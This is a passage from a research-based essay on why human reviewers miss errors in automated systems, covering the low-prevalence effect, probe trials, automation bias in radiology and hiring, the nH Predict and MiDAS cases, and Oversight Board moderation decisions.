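*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, July 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. On average, rarity raised the threshold by 1.8 standard deviations (confidence interval about 1.5 to 2.1), while sensitivity didn't change consistently. The paper found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

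The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which could mean that some weaker results were never published. Caruso and colleagues could also use fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria, because the others lacked the necessary data. Most of the low base rates they examined were between 2% and 5%, far above the rate a reviewer of an accurate system would encounter.

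Their new finding is that the threshold rose more when experimenters told people after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, people nearly always learn from this feedback that there was nothing to find, so they probably expect more strongly that the next image will be empty too. Summaries after each block of images had no reliable effect, but all the evidence on summaries came from one publication.

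People who audit passed cases seldom learn whether they missed something, so experiments with constant feedback may overstate how far their threshold for flagging an error rises. A developer who approves commands, by contrast, sees the work continue after nearly every approval, which may have much the same effect as being told "correct" each time.

Without feedback, the threshold can instead fall. Caruso and colleagues describe 2018 experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted items one at a time. As one category became rarer, people began to include items in it that they would previously have left out. A moderator who sees fewer threats might likewise start to treat rude jokes as threats. In reference labels, a rise in reported harm could therefore come from a change in the labeller's standard. However, researchers haven't reliably found this downward drift when people search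 for a target among other objects.

### Which remedies work?

Making people slow down has mostly failed to stop them from missing rare targets. Wolfe's group forced observers to wait before answering in 2007, and the low-prevalence effect persisted. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that many misses are hasty responses that people can correct if given the chance. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, report that they and other researchers couldn't replicate Fleck and Mitroff's result. According to Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, hasty key presses explain some misses in easy searches but not those in difficult ones. By analogy, an "Are you sure?" box might catch a slip of the finger, but it probably wouldn't help a developer who misjudged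 the command.

The evidence conflicts on whether a second reader helps. If two people each miss 30% of targets, both will miss only 9% if their errors are independent, but 30% if they miss the same targets. Chen and Howe say that pairs in the 2007 experiments did no better than their better member, because both tended to miss the same targets. Kunar and colleagues cite the same experiments, and a later study of their own, as evidence that double reading works. Wolfe (2024) found that errors in a letter search were mostly random, which favours a second reader. If either reader can raise the alarm, though, two people who each independently flag 5% of harmless cases will together flag nearly 10%.

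*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023) found that people detected rare targets better when the rewards for different targets were unequal. But when a target's reward and frequency conflicted, frequency had the stronger effect.

Kunar and colleagues tried ways other than money to motivate volunteers who had no training in reading mammograms. They told one group that most people miss 20% of cancers and that the group's members were missing around 40%, an invented figure. That group missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms, and was no better at telling mammograms with cancer from those without. Signing a pledge to do one's best reduced misses in a letter search but not in mammograms. Stressing the medical importance of the task reduced missed cancers, and an employer could do this honestly.

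Inserting bursts of frequent targets worked best among the remedies that Wolfe's group tried in 2007. Observers searched 1,000 luggage X-rays, 2% of which contained a target, without feedback. The researchers interspersed ten blocks of 40 images in which half the images contained a target, and gave observers feedback during those blocks. With the bursts, observers missed no larger a share of targets at 2% than at 50%. They also raised more false alarms, so the bursts had lowered their threshold for reporting a target without improving their sensitivity. Chen and Howe report that sensitivity did improve in two later studies, one with airport screeners and one with specialists who look for cervical cancer in cell samples. They add that the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images.

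When harm is rare, lowering the threshold adds many false alarms for each extra harmful case caught. For a reviewer with a *d*′ of 2, lowering it enough to reduce misses from 30% to 12% of harmful cases raises false alarms from 7% to about 20% of harmless cases. Among 10,000 cases of which 100 are harmful, the reviewer catches 18 more and raises about 1,300 more false alarms, or 74 for each extra catch. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the reviewer raises about 7,500 more false alarms for each extra catch.

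Another option is to choose reviewers who are good at finding rare targets. Peltier and Becker tested 141 students and found that those who searched well when targets were common also tended to do well when they were rare (a correlation of 0.67). Performance on common targets, together with measures of memory, attention, vigilance and introversion, explained more than half of the variation in students' ability to find rare ones. A test with common targets is much quicker than one with rare targets because it doesn't require thousands of images.

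### Probe trials

Probe trials are test cases that experimenters add to the normal work, usually telling the person right afterwards where the target was. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to find a letter T among shapes resembling an L. In the main task, 25 of 250 displays contained a T. The students found more of these real targets when the researchers added 50 probes, either scattered through the task or in one burst that included some displays without a T. False alarms stayed at about 2% or less.

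In a later experiment, 32 people looked for two different letters while the researchers tracked their eyes. They found 68% of the real targets without probes and 76% with them. The probes drew their gaze towards shapes resembling the letter that appeared more often in probes, and they completely overlooked fewer targets. Another experiment showed that probes help even without feedback, apparently because they make targets seem more common.

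The benefit didn't extend to new kinds of target. When every probe contained the same one of the two letters, people got better at finding only that letter. So seeded deletions might make a developer more alert to deletions without helping them notice leaked passwords. Becker and colleagues consider it an open question whether varied examples of a broad category, such as weapons, would help people find other members of that category.

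Chen and Howe were less successful with a similar method. They compared double reading with a scheme in which one person did the initial search and used the time saved to examine extra images that always contained a target. The extra images raised the base rate from 4% to 44%. In their more realistic experiment, with blurred discs standing for tumours, the scheme increased both hits and false alarms, with no convincing gain in sensitivity. They advised against a clinical trial.

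Airports in many countries already use probes through a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts a picture of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of a real bag. Screeners who detect the threat learn immediately that it was artificial, and those whose monthly results fall below a standard must take further training. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that had adopted the system detected more threats than airports that hadn't. But performance data from the system are classified, so outsiders can't easily determine which settings work best.

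An organisation that seeds a reviewer's queue with test cases has to choose between measuring performance and improving it. Becker's probes raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%, so the catch rate in those sessions would overstate how well the same people search without probes. Evans and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by adding cases slowly, but they needed nine months to insert 50 cancers across a whole practice. Heavy seeding is better for keeping reviewers alert, if it continues after the measurement ends.

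### Silent defects in an agent's code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) examined how people oversee a coding agent. Each of 36 participants completed six short Python tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with a visible failure and one with a silent defect. The visible failure caused an automatic check to fail, with a comment that exposed the problem. The silent defect passed the check, which participants knew covered only basic functionality.

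Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. Nearly everyone did some checking beyond the automatic test, but often the wrong kind. In one task, the code should have subtracted refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 23 of the 71 cases, participants made only general checks, such as asking the agent to check its own work. In another five, they produced output that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

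Participants' confidence did little to show whether a defect remained. In 34 of the 43 cases where one did, they rated their confidence that the solution met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Those who resolved a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who didn't, though some of the extra time presumably went into repairing it.

The timing of the visible failure may have mattered. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. An obvious explanation is that the failure made them suspicious and a single success reassured them.

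These numbers are too small to rely on. If each task is treated as independent, the confidence intervals run from 29% to 71% for the 12 of 24 and from under 1% to 41% for the 1 of 11. The 11 tasks came from only six people, and a test that accounted for this gave a *p*-value of 0.046. One more repaired defect in the smaller group would probably have pushed it above the usual limit of 0.05. The tasks also varied greatly in difficulty. Participants fixed 8% of the defects in the hardest and 75% in the easiest. The difference remained after an adjustment for difficulty, but Dissanayake and colleagues still call it suggestive. Overall, participants fixed about 40% of silent defects whether the visible failure came earlier or later in the round.

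The defects were also common, appearing in two of every three solutions, so the experiment doesn't test the low-prevalence effect. It can't show how people would perform after a hundred correct solutions in a row, but it does show that they can miss most silent defects even when defects are common.

### From pictures to logs and commands

The formula for the best threshold applies to any yes-or-no judgement. Researchers have also found low-prevalence effects when people compare faces, identify cancerous blood cells or look for hazards on the road. People who read commands are probably affected too.

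The remedies may not transfer as well to reviewing commands, because many of them are meant to change where people look. In Becker's eye-tracking experiment without probes, people never looked at about 18% of the targets. A developer can read all of a six-line command and still not know that it deletes a colleague's work. Extra time could be more useful here than in visual search, if the developer spends it looking up what the command does or testing it somewhere safe.

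Some logs leave out the information a reader needs to spot an error. In Claude Code's default log, a destructive deletion can look the same as a routine test. When it does, the reader's *d*′, or ability to tell the two apart, is zero. Lowering the threshold would then only make the reader flag more entries at random, and bursts and rewards couldn't help the reader choose which ones to flag.

Another reason for caution is that few experiments have tested errors as rare as harmful commands may be. If a developer approves 200 commands a day and 1 in 10,000 is harmful, they encounter a harmful one about every 50 working days. The luggage game suggests that performance keeps getting worse as targets become rarer than 1%, but its players were looking for pictures of known objects, and missing one did no real harm.

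In *Ironies of automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people to deal with rare and often difficult failures, while taking over the routine work that gave them the practice to handle those failures. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed people, one of whom said that their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI generated everything.

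Skill seemed to matter in the experiment. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, although one group had only seven people and the other six. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If years of approving commands make a developer worse at judging them, *d*′ falls, and lowering the threshold can offset the extra misses only by adding false alarms.

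Seeded cases could restore some of the practice, especially if developers have to diagnose and repair the fault as well as reject the command. But seeded cases can only cover failures that someone has thought of, and Becker's participants got no better at finding the letter that never appeared in a probe.

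## Why do reviewers accept wrong machine decisions?

Reviewers sometimes judge a case correctly and follow the machine's wrong answer anyway. In the simulation reported in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainee radiologists classified breast images, saw an AI estimate of each patient's risk, and recommended what to do next. When the estimate was wrong and the trainee had classified the image correctly, the trainee still changed the recommendation to fit the estimate 19.4% of the time. These trainees had already read the image correctly, so more practice at spotting tumours wouldn't have helped, and the low-prevalence effect can't explain their mistake.

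Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output, or its lack of a warning, when other evidence shows it is wrong. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), describe two kinds of error it causes. In an error of commission, a person does what the machine wrongly recommends, as when a moderator bans a harmless account because the software flagged it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, as when a developer sees a destructive command and does nothing because the classifier didn't block it. Parasuraman and Manzey found both errors among experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions can't prevent them.

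The two errors have partly different causes. *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports an experiment in which participants made errors of omission because their vigilance lapsed, and errors of commission because they neglected other information and believed the machine's judgement was better.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of automation bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed these ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the system. The first 10 suggested ratings were correct, which gave the system credibility, and 12 of the next 40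 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The size of the drop probably doesn't carry over to hospitals, where radiologists would soon stop trusting a product that was wrong on 12 of 40 images. Correct suggestions may also have raised the figures in the first column, so the table may overstate the harm compared with reading alone. But even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Warning reviewers that a system is unreliable may not help much. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) cites research in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice on chest X-rays despite such a warning.

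Some of this deference is reasonable. Suppose that a decision is yes or no, that the machine is right with probability *r* and the reviewer with probability *h*, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree,

probability that the machine is right = *r*(1 − *h*) / [*r*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *r*)].

This probability is above 50% whenever *r* is greater than *h*. A radiologist who is right 80% of the time and has just seen ten good suggestions in a row might put *r* at 90%. The formula then gives 69%, so following the machine seems the better choice. Over the next 40 images, *r* was only 70%, which gives 37%, but nothing required the radiologists to notice the change. These numbers are rough because BI-RADS has more than two categories.

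The formula is more awkward for people who oversee very accurate systems. If the machine is right 99.9% of the time and the reviewer 95%, the machine is right in 98% of their disagreements. A reviewer who always defers to the machine will make the fewest mistakes overall but catch none of the machine's. To do better, the reviewer needs evidence that the machine didn't have, or a way to check its decision, such as running the command on a copy of the database. A 2% chance that the machine is wrong may well justify a check if the command could erase the original database.

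### Recruiters with a discriminatory adviser

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether people would filter out bad advice if they knew what was wrong with it. The participants were 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. Some decided alone, while others had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told people advised by the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much each characteristic had contributed to an applicant's grade.

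The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one, but they didn't follow either very closely. When a model's output clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice. Yet this weak influence changed the outcome. Participants favoured women without AI, but this preference disappeared with the fair model, and they favoured men with the discriminatory one.

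The professionals trusted discriminatory advice as much as other advice, although they weren't too trusting in general. An organisation that monitored only how often they agreed with the model wouldn't have noticed the problem.

The payment scheme makes the result harder to interpret. Participants earned more if the applicant they chose performed well at adding numbers or repaid more money, and most would have earned more by always following either model. This gave them a financial reason to accept discriminatory advice and none to reject it. Real employers may create similar incentives. In follow-up interviews, participants said they saw their role as representing their employer's perspective, and they weren't willing to challenge its guidelines.

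### When people correct the machine

The child-welfare staff in the Allegheny County study that Green cites did better. They use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate, and a technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

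These workers knew what the caller had reported, which the score didn't include because it relied on administrative records. They could therefore have a good reason to disagree with a machine that was usually right. The recruiters, by contrast, saw only the characteristics the model had already graded.

Experience also helped in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025). Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI, which sometimes marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) where there was none. On those scans, inexperienced readers gave the lowest suspicion rating in 19 of 30 readings without AI and in 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave it in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

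It is unclear why very experienced readers resisted the machine here and not on the mammograms. One possibility is that a mark on a scan shows the reader exactly which vessel to inspect, whereas a category on a scale doesn't identify a location. But there were only 30 readings, and a somewhat larger group of experts might have shown some effect.

### nH Predict and the 1% target

People in all of these studies were free to disagree, but at work they can face consequences for disagreeing. Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, pay for rehabilitation in nursing homes after a hospital stay. Many plans hired naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, to manage this care. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of 6 million earlier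 patients and estimates how many days of care the patient will need.

Officially, two people then review the case. A case manager runs the algorithm, collects the medical records and recommends either paying for more days or ending payment. A physician employed as a medical reviewer makes the final decision.

Ross and Herman (2023), reporters for the health news outlet STAT, described the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. An algorithm estimated a stay of 16.6 days, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, although her medical notes recorded that she couldn't dress herself or go to the bathroom without help. A naviHealth medical director had cited the estimate two days before the denial. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and ruled that the insurer owed her for over three weeks of treatment.

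Walter's case dates from 2019. Former employees told Ross and Herman that staff lost much of their discretion after UnitedHealth took over naviHealth. According to internal documents, naviHealth set a target in 2022 for case managers to keep patients' stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected. In 2023 it lowered the target to less than 1%.

The 1% target applied to a case manager's patients as a group. If the algorithm allotted ten patients 100 days in total, they could stay 101. One case manager had 27 patients and, in a recent week, 40. If 27 patients are each allotted 17 days, the target leaves fewer than five extra days among them. A single patient who needs ten more days would put the group over the target, unless others leave early.

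These case managers often believed the algorithm was wrong. In 2021, staff objected when physician reviewers ended payment for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one of the reviewers "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A training document suggested this reply to nursing homes that thought a patient could not safely leave: "Why would this patient be any different?" Amber Lynch, a case manager, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing paperwork deadlines and performance goals, which included the length-of-stay target.

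UnitedHealth disputes this account. It told Ross and Herman that medical directors base denials on Medicare's criteria, and naviHealth said that the 1% target used company-wide data and was one of several performance measures. According to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* (2026), UnitedHealth says that qualified physicians, not AI, determine what care is medically necessary.

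A lawsuit by patients and their families may settle whether nH Predict decides coverage. Their contract claims survived because the plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims. In March 2026, an order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* (2026) required the company to disclose whether it had designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also hand over performance evaluations of care coordinators and medical directors, and records of how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool. The order left open whether the tool decides coverage. In September, the court gave the plaintiffs until mid-October to disclose their experts, so the case was still far from a verdict.

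Official figures on nursing-home admissions also suggest that human review failed to catch many wrong denials. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) reports that the insurer UnitedHealthcare denied 1.4% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility in 2019 and 12.6% in 2022. Its denial rate for all types of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%, so anyone who followed only the overall rate would have missed the increase.

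The US health department's Office of Inspector General later examined requests from June 2024. According to its report, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), insurers overturned 97% of the naviHealth admission denials that patients appealed. Across all the insurers in the review, patients and their doctors appealed only 18% of admission denials. UnitedHealthcare says that nH Predict didn't decide admissions, and neither set of figures shows what role the algorithm played.

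### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency kept a record that shows how much difference its employees made. In October 2013 it introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect fraudulent unemployment claims. The US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit set out the plaintiffs' account of the system in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019).

MiDAS compared claims with employers' wage records. It sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over three months, so someone who worked for six weeks and then lost the job could seem to have been earning while on benefits. Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake with annual income. The agency running MiDAS then sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used. If they didn't answer within ten days, MiDAS could find them guilty of fraud by default.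 Penalties reached four times the disputed benefits, and the agency could collect them from wages and tax refunds.

In 2017, the agency published a review of fraud findings from the system's first two years. MiDAS had made 40,195 of them by itself, and 85% were wrong. Employees had played some part in another 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong.

Employee review may have halved the error rate, although the agency may also have given employees different kinds of cases. Employees still let through about 9,900 false accusations. They had the authority to reject a finding, but their files probably gave them little reason to. A typical file would have contained a wage discrepancy and an unanswered questionnaire. Neither would have shown that the discrepancy came from averaging or that the claimant had never seen the questions. The employee would have had to contact the claimant or the employer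 to find out. The state stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

### The moral crumple zone

When such a decision turns out to be wrong, the person who signed it is easy to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone" (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the person closest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the system and its makers.

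One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control panel light led operators to think a relief valve had closed, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The valve was stuck open. The operators took much of the blame for misreading the situation. A developer who reads "accept" in a permission log could be misled in the same way.

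The idea fits some reviewers better than others. In its defence, UnitedHealth says its physicians are responsible for denials. If Ross and Herman's account is right, these physicians had the medical records and the final say, so a physician who ended payment without reading the file deserves some of the blame. The case managers had much less control. If they asked for more days, they could miss their target, and if they didn't, they could face angry families.

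A simple model shows why someone might sign off on a decision they believe is wrong. Let *q* be the probability, in the reviewer's opinion, that the machine is wrong, and *s* the chance that a wrong decision comes to light. *B* is the cost to the reviewer of being blamed for it, and *C* is the cost to the reviewer of overriding the machine, such as a missed target. A reviewer who thought only of their own position would override the machine if

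*q* × *s* × *B* > *C*.

Suppose that wrong decisions come to light only through appeals, and people appeal 18% of them. Even a reviewer who is certain that the machine is wrong would override it only if being blamed were more than about 5.6 times as bad for them as overriding. Most reviewers also care about the patient, and the former case managers clearly did. But the employer largely determines *C*, the burden of overriding, and teaching reviewers about automation bias doesn't lower it.

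### Judging first, giving reasons and other remedies

The EDPS's suggestion that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the machine's has some experimental support. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs that make people think before accepting an AI's answer, including one that asked for their own decision first. Together, the designs reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with showing only an explanation. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so an organisation that chooses its review software by user satisfaction may well reject them.

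Reviewers can still be misled by a wrong machine decision after judging the case themselves. Participants in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) interpreted X-rays before they saw any AI feedback and could then change their minds. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points for students). If these effects stayed the same whatever the AI's accuracy, the feedback would raise the whole group's average accuracy as long as the AI was right more than about 26% of the time. Even then, the feedback could do more harm than good if the AI's rare errors are the ones with serious consequences.

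Reviewers can also keep their first judgement for the wrong reason. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed only their confidence, they said this was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. A log of decisions would show no change in these cases.

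Former naviHealth employees said that managers questioned those who deviated from the algorithm, which made agreement the easy option. Requiring reasons for agreement too would at least make agreeing as much work as disagreeing. In the closest controlled experiment, by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people made fewer errors of both omission and commission when they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. That supports holding reviewers accountable for accuracy, but it doesn't show that requiring a written reason for every approval would work. Reviewers with hundreds of approvals a day would probably start pasting in the same sentence.

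Explanations have worked less well. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission test questions with an AI's help. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The recruiters and bankers could see exactly how gender and nationality affected each grade, yet they followed the discriminatory model as often as the fair one. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, in The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment its writers ran, in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice.

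Whether an explanation helps may depend on its format. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) cites a Stanford analysis which found that explanations reduce over-reliance if checking them is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to check. A list of the files that a blocked or approved command would delete might meet the first condition, but a paragraph on why the classifier labeled the command safe probably wouldn't.

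The case for lower caseloads is strong, but it rests more on common sense than on controlled tests. In the workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers graded by an AI, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. More time would help reviewers who haven't read the file. It would do less for the trainees who read the image correctly and then deferred to the machine, or for reviewers with a target to meet. If naviHealth had halved a case manager's 27 patients, the 1% target would have allowed only about two extra days in total across the remaining patients, and one slow recovery would have broken the target even sooner than with the full caseload.

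## Can reviewing individual edge cases correct what the figures miss?

Even a reviewer with plenty of time and no target to meet can get stuck on an edge case, a rare or borderline case that the rules or training data don't clearly cover. The deciding facts may be missing, two rules may conflict, or careful people may read the same rule differently. Until someone settles the right answer, nobody can say whether the software made an error.

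### Why reviewers disagree

The social network Bluesky publishes every label its moderation service applies, so outsiders can check them. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, drew 1,000 posts that the service had given a harm label in 2025 and another 1,000 at random. Two of the researchers judged every post safe or unsafe under Bluesky's own policies. They agreed on 1,827 of the 2,000, or 91%, and a third researcher settled the other 173. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.80, which is fairly high for judgements of this kind (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

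In their final verdicts, the researchers agreed with the service on 83.7% of the posts it had labelled, but agreement varied by label. They agreed that all 111 sampled posts labelled "porn" were unsafe, but agreed on only 51% of those labelled "rude". Nearly all of the "rude" posts were replies, and the researchers read each reply without the post it answered. Across all labels, they agreed with the service on 91% of posts that started a thread and 72% of replies. Bluesky's moderators may have seen the whole thread, so some of the apparent false positives could be the researchers' mistakes.

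*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes three other sources of disagreement: reviewers misunderstand the task, the policy is ambiguous, or people hold different values. The study analysed 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety. Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, although the instructions asked only about the chatbot's replies. Better instructions could fix that. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing. The safety experts who wrote the reference labels had called this safe, but Oesterling and colleagues think the raters had a point, because the policy didn't specify whether changing the subject is enough. In such a case someone has to rewrite the rule, and a majority vote hides that need.

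Disagreements about values are even harder to resolve. When a user insisted that the Earth is flat and the chatbot kindly changed the subject to Mount Everest, millennial raters tended to call the reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. AI reviewers disagree too. Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label text about drugs and weapons, and every pair disagreed on 10% to 20% of the samples.

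### What disagreement does to an error rate

Suppose that a classifier is wrong on a share *w* of cases, that the reference labels are wrong on a share *e*, and that the two kinds of mistake are independent. Then

measured error rate = *w*(1 − *e*) + *e*(1 − *w*).

Two reviewers who each err independently on 4.5% of cases would disagree about as often as the two in the Bluesky study. If one of them supplied the labels, a classifier with a true error rate of 0.4% would appear to have one of 4.9%. Halving the classifier's errors would lower the measured rate only to 4.7%. A majority vote among three such reviewers would be wrong on about 0.6% of cases, still more often than the classifier.

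The 4.5% is probably too high for ordinary traffic, because half of the posts in the Bluesky sample already had a harm label. But the assumption that the two researchers erred independently is too generous, because neither had the rest of the thread. They could make the same mistake about a reply, and their agreement would then look like evidence that they were right.

Disputes matter even more when harm is rare. The researchers judged 27 of the 1,000 random posts unsafe, and Bluesky had labelled 6 of them, a catch rate of 22%. With so few unsafe posts, the confidence interval runs from about 9% to 42%. A stricter reading of the policy that added ten missed posts to the 27 would lower the catch rate to 16%, while a more lenient reading that removed ten of the missed posts would raise it to 35%. Either change would affect only 1% of the sample, and the confidence interval doesn't account for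 it.

Test designers sometimes leave out disputed cases. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that moderate posts combining images and text, excludes any case that its experts couldn't label without unsupported assumptions, for example about the poster's intent. This makes sense for comparing models, but the error rate then omits some of the hardest decisions. Suppose a tenth of a platform's cases are unclear, and people would later overturn half of the system's decisions on those and 2% of the rest. The error rate on the benchmark would be 2%, but people would overturn 6.8% of all the system's decisions.

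### One Instagram post, then fifteen more

Meta, then called Facebook, set up the Oversight Board in 2020 as an independent body that hears appeals about posts. One of its first decisions, *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, concerned a picture that a user in Brazil posted on Instagram that October, breast cancer awareness month. The picture contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered nipples. A classifier trained to detect nudity removed the post.

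Two sets of rules applied. Facebook's Community Standards, which also cover Instagram, expressly allowed uncovered nipples for breast cancer awareness. Instagram's own guidelines made exceptions for mastectomy scars and breastfeeding but didn't mention awareness. The removal notice cited only Instagram's guidelines. Once the Board had established which rules took precedence, it found the case easy.

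The user's appeal to the company failed. Facebook discovered its mistake only when the Board took the case, and it restored the post in early December, well after the campaign month. It then argued that there was nothing left to decide, but the Board disagreed and overturned the removal in January 2021. The Board also recommended that the company continuously audit "a statistically representative sample of automated content removal decisions". Such an audit could find the same mistake in posts whose authors never complained.

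In its response that February, Meta disputed the Board's view that the error happened because the software failed to recognise the words "breast cancer" in Portuguese. Some people mention breast cancer to get forbidden images past the filter, so the software can't exempt every post that contains the words. Awareness posts are also so rare compared with forbidden nudity that the classifier had few examples to learn from.

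According to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*, the company introduced better text detection in July 2021. In one 30-day period in early 2023, this sent an extra 2,500 posts to human reviewers that the software would previously have removed. That figure doesn't measure how many allowed posts stayed up after review, or how many awareness posts the software still removed.

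An audit could have estimated that last number. In its February response, Meta did not answer the audit recommendation separately. The Oversight Board's *Breast Self-Exam* (2024) reports that Meta later described the audit as work it already did, but published nothing to demonstrate this. That decision concerned an educational video from 2014, which Meta had removed after nine years on Facebook.

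In May 2025, the Board reviewed 15 more awareness posts. The Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) describes drawings of symptoms, photographs of mastectomy scars and nipple tattoos, and personal stories, posted in 11 countries in October and November 2024. Meta had removed all 15 and restored them after the Board brought the appeals to its attention. The Board now considered that Meta had never addressed the audit recommendation, because it had merged that recommendation with the one about text detection.

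Fifteen mistakes don't prove that the 2021 improvements failed. Meta may have handled thousands of similar posts correctly, and the Board receives only the cases of people who keep appealing. But without published audit results, nobody outside the company can tell whether these removals became rarer between 2020 and 2024.

### 210 successful appeals

The company didn't know about its mistake in the breast cancer case, but in the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), it had a figure that should have revealed its mistake.

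A Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of the national police crest in which three officers beat a person on the ground. Sixteen months later, Meta's software removed it because it matched an image in a Media Matching Service bank, a list of banned images whose copies the software can remove automatically. A human reviewer had mistakenly added the cartoon to a bank for criminal organisations. The requirement that two reviewers agree before an image entered that bank did not prevent the mistake.

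The software removed other copies of the cartoon too. Of the people affected, 215 appealed and 210 won. The user whose case reached the Board had lost their earlier appeal because the reviewer decided the cartoon broke a different rule. Meta later accepted that this decision was also wrong.

Reviewers on appeal got almost every case right, yet the cartoon stayed in the bank and could keep triggering removals. Meta's system for finding banked images with many successful appeals alerted the engineering team around the time of the removal. But a month later, when the Board raised the case, nobody had reviewed the image and taken it out. Meta couldn't say when it would have acted on the alert.

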